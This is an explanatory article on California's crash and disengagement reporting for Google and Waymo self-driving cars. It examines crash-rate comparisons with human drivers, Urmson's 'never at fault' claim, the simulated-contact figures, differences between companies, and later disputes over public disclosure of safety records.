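From September 2014, every company with a California testing permit had to report each crash to the DMV and file a yearly report on its disengagements. The DMV kept the crash reports secret until the Associated Press challenged it in 2015. Most described minor collisions in which another driver hit one of Google's cars. The disengagement reports showed more about the software because they included Google's estimates of how often its cars would have hit something without a test driver.

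### How the crash reports came out

Quartz, which had published Harris's story on Google's letter the year before, requested the crash reports under the California Public Records Act. It is uncertain whether Harris made the request. The DMV refused, citing a section of the state's Vehicle Code that keeps reports of traffic injuries and deaths confidential. Bryant Walker Smith, by then a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Quartz that this was "a tenuous stretch". He suspected that officials wanted to protect the companies from scrutiny, or hoped that secrecy would make the companies more candid.

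*Self-driving cars getting hit in California* (Pritchard, 2015), published by the Associated Press on May 11, reported that four of the state's 48 licensed test cars had been in accidents since September. Three belonged to Google and one to Delphi, a parts supplier. The DMV confirmed only the total, and an anonymous person who knew the reports supplied some of the details. Delphi shared its report, but Google would not discuss its three accidents in detail.

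Urmson responded the same day with a blog post saying that Google's cars had been in 11 minor accidents over six years and 1.7 million miles, including miles driven by people. "Not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident," he wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google acknowledges 11 accidents with its self-driving cars*. Google had released no records, so readers could not verify his account.

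The DMV had also refused a request from the Associated Press, which argued that the agency was misapplying the confidentiality law. *California reveals details of self-driving car accidents* (Pritchard, 2015) reports that the DMV reversed its decision on June 18 and released six reports with personal details blacked out. By then Google was publishing short accounts of its accidents, and the reports added little except dates, times and the models of the other cars, but the public no longer depended on Google to keep publishing.

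The dispute also revealed that DMV officials had not known about eight accidents involving Google's cars between 2010 and July 2014 until the company mentioned them on a conference call in April 2015. State law already required drivers to report to the DMV any accident that caused more than $750 in damage. Google's spokeswoman did not know whether the company had reported any of the eight. She also did not know what the damage had cost, because Google repaired its cars in-house.

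### Did Google's cars crash more often than human drivers?

Google's three crashes had happened in about 140,000 miles, a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 miles. Pritchard compared this with a national rate of about 0.3 per 100,000 for reported crashes that damaged only property. On those figures, Google's cars crashed seven times as often. The longer record of 11 accidents in 1.7 million miles is a rate of about 0.65 per 100,000, roughly twice the national figure.

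However, Google had to report every minor accident, and ordinary drivers often don't. In its monthly report for May 2015, Google (2015) said that up to 55% of minor accidents go unreported, and thought the true share was higher. If 55% is right, the human rate is about 0.67 accidents per 100,000 miles, almost the same as Google's rate over six years.

Google's rate since September was still about three times that, but it was based on only three crashes. A driver whose true rate was 0.67 would have at least three crashes in 140,000 miles about 7% of the time. One of the three was also barely a crash, since another car's mirror brushed a sensor on a Lexus waiting at a red light and neither car was damaged. The figures are therefore too sparse to show whether Google's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

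The accident descriptions are more informative than the accident rate. Google's report describes 12 accidents, including one that happened after Urmson's post. In eight of them, another vehicle hit Google's car from behind, usually while Google's car was stopped or barely moving. Google's drivers and software were probably not to blame for those eight, although a car that hesitates more than people expect may get hit more often.

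Under Medford's proposal to exempt crashes with a human driving, Google would not have had to report an accident in February 2015. Another driver rolled through a stop sign toward a Lexus in autonomous mode. The software began to brake, the test driver took over just before the impact, and Google recorded the car as being in manual mode.

### Was the car never the cause?

Urmson's claim covered only the software's driving. In August 2011, a Google employee running an errand in one of the Priuses drove into the back of a stopped car. He was driving manually, so the accident did not contradict Urmson, but by the usual standard Google was at fault.

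By January 2016, some time after Urmson's post, the cars had been in 17 accidents, and Fortune (2016) still reported that Google was never at fault. On February 14, a Lexus in autonomous mode hit a public bus in Mountain View. The car had moved toward the right side of a wide lane to turn, found sandbags around a storm drain, and pulled back to the left at 2 miles per hour, striking the side of the bus as it passed at 15. *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) reported that nobody was hurt.

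Google said in a statement, "We clearly bear some responsibility." Urmson agreed, but said the matter was "not black and white", because the software had seen the bus and predicted that it would slow down. The test driver also expected this and did not take over. When a test driver shares the software's mistake in this way, the disengagement figures don't include it.

The bus collision came nine months after Urmson's claim, so it doesn't show that the claim was false when he made it. A 2018 article in The New Yorker is more damaging to the claim. According to The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries*, which quotes the article at length, Levandowski changed the software in 2011 so he could take the cars on otherwise forbidden routes. He then took a Google executive, Isaac Taylor, for a ride to defend the decision. Their Prius failed to make room for a Camry joining the freeway.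 The Camry's driver swerved onto the shoulder and then spun across the road into the median. Levandowski, acting as the test driver, swerved to avoid the Camry and injured Taylor's spine so badly that Taylor later needed several operations. The two men did not go back to check on the other driver, and nobody told the police that self-driving software was involved.

Google's list of 12 accidents has only one entry for 2011, the crash during the errand. The list may omit the freeway incident because the Prius apparently never touched the Camry. If so, the "not once" claim was true only of collisions involving Google's car, and most people would still say the software had caused an accident. Urmson's description of the accidents as "light damage, no injuries" would be misleading for the same reason. Former executives also told The New Yorker that the early program had recorded more than a dozen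 accidents, at least three of them serious.

The account relies on people who spoke years later, after a bitter lawsuit over Levandowski's move to Uber. Google declined to discuss the incidents. But the account is specific, with a named victim and lasting injuries. California's later rule would probably have required a report, because it covered any accident that resulted from operating a test car and hurt someone, even if the cars didn't touch.

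### What counted as a disengagement

California required companies to report a disengagement only if it followed a detected technology failure or was necessary for safe operation. According to Waymo (2016), the DMV said it limited the rule this way so that companies would not report every "common or routine disengagement".

Google's reports left out most disengagements. Its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, often because a driver wanted a smoother ride or was unsure what a cyclist would do. The company told its drivers to take over whenever they were in doubt, and afterward it had to decide which takeovers had been necessary for safety.

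Google did this partly by simulation. Engineers replayed the car's recording of the events before each takeover to predict what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. They could also vary the speeds and angles to see whether a slightly different situation would have ended worse. If the car touched something in the simulation, Google called the event a simulated contact.

Simulating what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over is a sensible way to learn from takeovers, and better than treating them all alike. But Google built the simulator and chose which results to report, and those results depend on how well the simulator predicts other people's behavior. Before the Mountain View collision, the car's software wrongly predicted that the bus would slow down. If the test driver had taken over in time and the simulator had made the same prediction, it would have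 shown no collision.

### Google's first two reports

Google filed its first report through Google Auto LLC at the end of 2015. The table compares it with the next report, which the company filed as Waymo.

| | 14 months to November 2015 | 12 months to November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles on California roads | 424,331 | 635,868 |
| Reportable disengagements | 341 | 124 |
| Technology failures per 1,000 miles | 0.64 | 0.07 |
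| Driver takeovers per 1,000 miles | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Simulated contacts | 13 | 9 |

The 341 disengagements in the first report consisted of 272 technology failures and 69 driver takeovers. Technology failures became rarer during the period, from one every 785 miles at the start to one every 5,318 miles at the end. In 2016 the average was about one every 14,000 miles.

Driver takeovers showed no clear trend in the first report. Their rate fell by 19% in 2016, from about one every 6,100 miles to one every 7,700, a change small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all of the 75% drop in disengagements that Waymo reported for 2016 therefore came from fewer technology failures.

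The two categories measure different things. A technology failure was mainly a fault the car detected, such as a broken wire between its main and backup systems or an odd GPS reading. The car alerted the driver with a sound and a light, and in 2016 drivers took control in 0.9 seconds on average. Fewer of these failures meant that the car was more reliable, or possibly that the alarm was less sensitive, since Google set the thresholds. Takeovers were a better test of how well the software drove, because they included cases where it misjudged a situation without detecting the error. Those cases barely improved, although the cars may also have been attempting harder driving.

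The 13 simulated contacts are the most useful figure for judging safety. Google attributed ten of them to the car's own behavior, and two of those ten were with traffic cones. The other eight work out to about 1.9 per 100,000 miles, nearly three times the human crash rate of 0.67 estimated above. The comparison is rough because some of the contacts might have been trivial. However, the car's rate counts only its own mistakes, while the human rate includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Based on Google's own assessment of these contacts, the software without someone there to correct it was probably not yet as safe as a human driver.

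Google was meanwhile pressing regulators to allow cars without a steering wheel or pedals. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit that often criticized the company, asked how it could propose such a car when its drivers had felt they had to intervene 69 times. The Next Web's *Google's self driving cars failed 272 times and had 13 near misses* (2016) quoted him and reported that the cars "would have crashed 13 times", which was strong wording because the 13 included contact with traffic cones. Simpson had a good point about the takeovers, but the 272 failures were a weaker argument because a car that detects a fault might be able to stop safely by itself.

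Smith asked about the 2016 report whether Waymo's cars could have pulled over after a failure instead of immediately handing control to the driver. Simulated contacts fell to nine that year, even though the cars drove 50% more miles. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small enough that luck may explain part of the change.

### Comparing companies

Google's figures looked much better than other companies'. In the first year, Mercedes-Benz reported 967 disengagements in 1,337 miles and Bosch reported 625 in 935 miles, according to Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times*. Tesla reported none but did not state its mileage.

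Harris (2017), in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, analyzed the reports for 2016 and explained why comparing companies' disengagement rates doesn't work. Bosch's rate was thousands of times higher than Waymo's, but each company counted disengagements differently. The companies also used their permits for different purposes. Only Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company, had large, general testing programs, while some carmakers seemed to borrow a local car occasionally to collect data for a particular project. Tesla reported 182 disengagements that year, almost all from four cars over one long weekend in October, when it may have been filming a promotional video.

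Harris's opening was less careful, saying that a self-driving car had "failed about every 3 hours" in California in 2016. That is true in calendar time, since 2,578 disengagements in a year average one every 3.4 hours statewide, but a reader could easily take it to mean hours of driving. More than half of the disengagements came from Bosch's three cars, which drove 983 miles in total. None of the 2,578 disengagements led to an accident.

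A company could also avoid filing these reports by testing outside California. Uber withdrew its self-driving Volvos from San Francisco rather than apply for a permit, and kept testing in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which did not require companies to report disengagements.

### The case against the measure

Medford had warned in 2014 that disengagement counts would mislead people. Urmson made the same argument in February 2020, when he was running Aurora, another self-driving company. In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, Urmson (2020) wrote that people treated the reports as a "report card", and that this was "misguided" because a mile on an empty highway is not comparable to a mile in a dense city. In 2019 Aurora's cars met about three times as many vehicles per mile as the year before, and nearly ten times as many pedestrians. Its disengagement rate hardly changed, going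 from 11.5 to 10.6 per 1,000 autonomous miles.

Urmson had a reason to play down the measure, since Aurora's rate was about 50 times Waymo's in 2016, but he was right about the comparison. His own example suggests, though, that the figures are useful with some context, since a steady rate in much busier traffic is a sign of progress. The more serious problem is that a company could lower its rate by choosing easier roads, raising the threshold for an alert or deciding that fewer takeovers had been necessary. Readers of the reports could check the choice of roads only roughly and could not check the other two.

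### What the public can see now

The records that might have answered such questions became harder to get. In October 2021 someone asked the DMV for Waymo's application to put its cars into public service. Waymo wanted to withhold parts of it, including its analyses of collisions, its assessments of disengagements, and how and when its cars hand control to test drivers, according to The Next Web. The requester challenged the redactions, and the DMV told Waymo that it would release the full application unless a court blocked the release.

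That led to Waymo's 2022 lawsuit, in which the DMV did not oppose an injunction. Nobody appeared in court to argue for disclosure, according to the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022). Judge Shelleyanne Chang found that Waymo was very likely to win because it had submitted detailed declarations about its trade secrets and there was no evidence that they concealed fraud. O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) confirms that the court granted the injunction on February 22.

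The order was preliminary and followed a one-sided hearing, so it is weak evidence that the public had no right to the material. It did not affect the routine crash and disengagement reports, but those were brief, and the withheld analyses would have helped outsiders judge whether Waymo was classifying events fairly.

The April 2026 rules replace the annual disengagement reports with reports of system failures. Companies testing with a driver must file these every month, giving the time, the location and a plain-language description of the cause. The California DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably, and a takeover counts only if the driver was responding to such a failure.

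This removes a lot of noise but may also remove the most informative events. It is unclear whether a car that is working normally but misjudges a bus has had a "malfunction". If not, companies would no longer have to report a takeover like the ones behind Google's simulated contacts, unless it also involved hard braking or a crash.

Companies applying to test or deploy cars without a driver must also describe their safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe. The DMV noted that the Public Records Act exempts confidential business information from disclosure, so the public may not see the most detailed evidence.

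Waymo's driverless service has no test drivers, so their disengagements are no longer a useful measure of its safety. The state instead receives Waymo's reports of crashes, hard braking and stuck cars, and now of miles driven. Waymo also publishes comparisons of its crash rate with estimates for human drivers in the cities where it operates. It has now driven enough miles for such comparisons to be meaningful, while Google's 140,000 miles in 2015 were too few. The comparisons still depend on a fair estimate of the crashes that human drivers never report.
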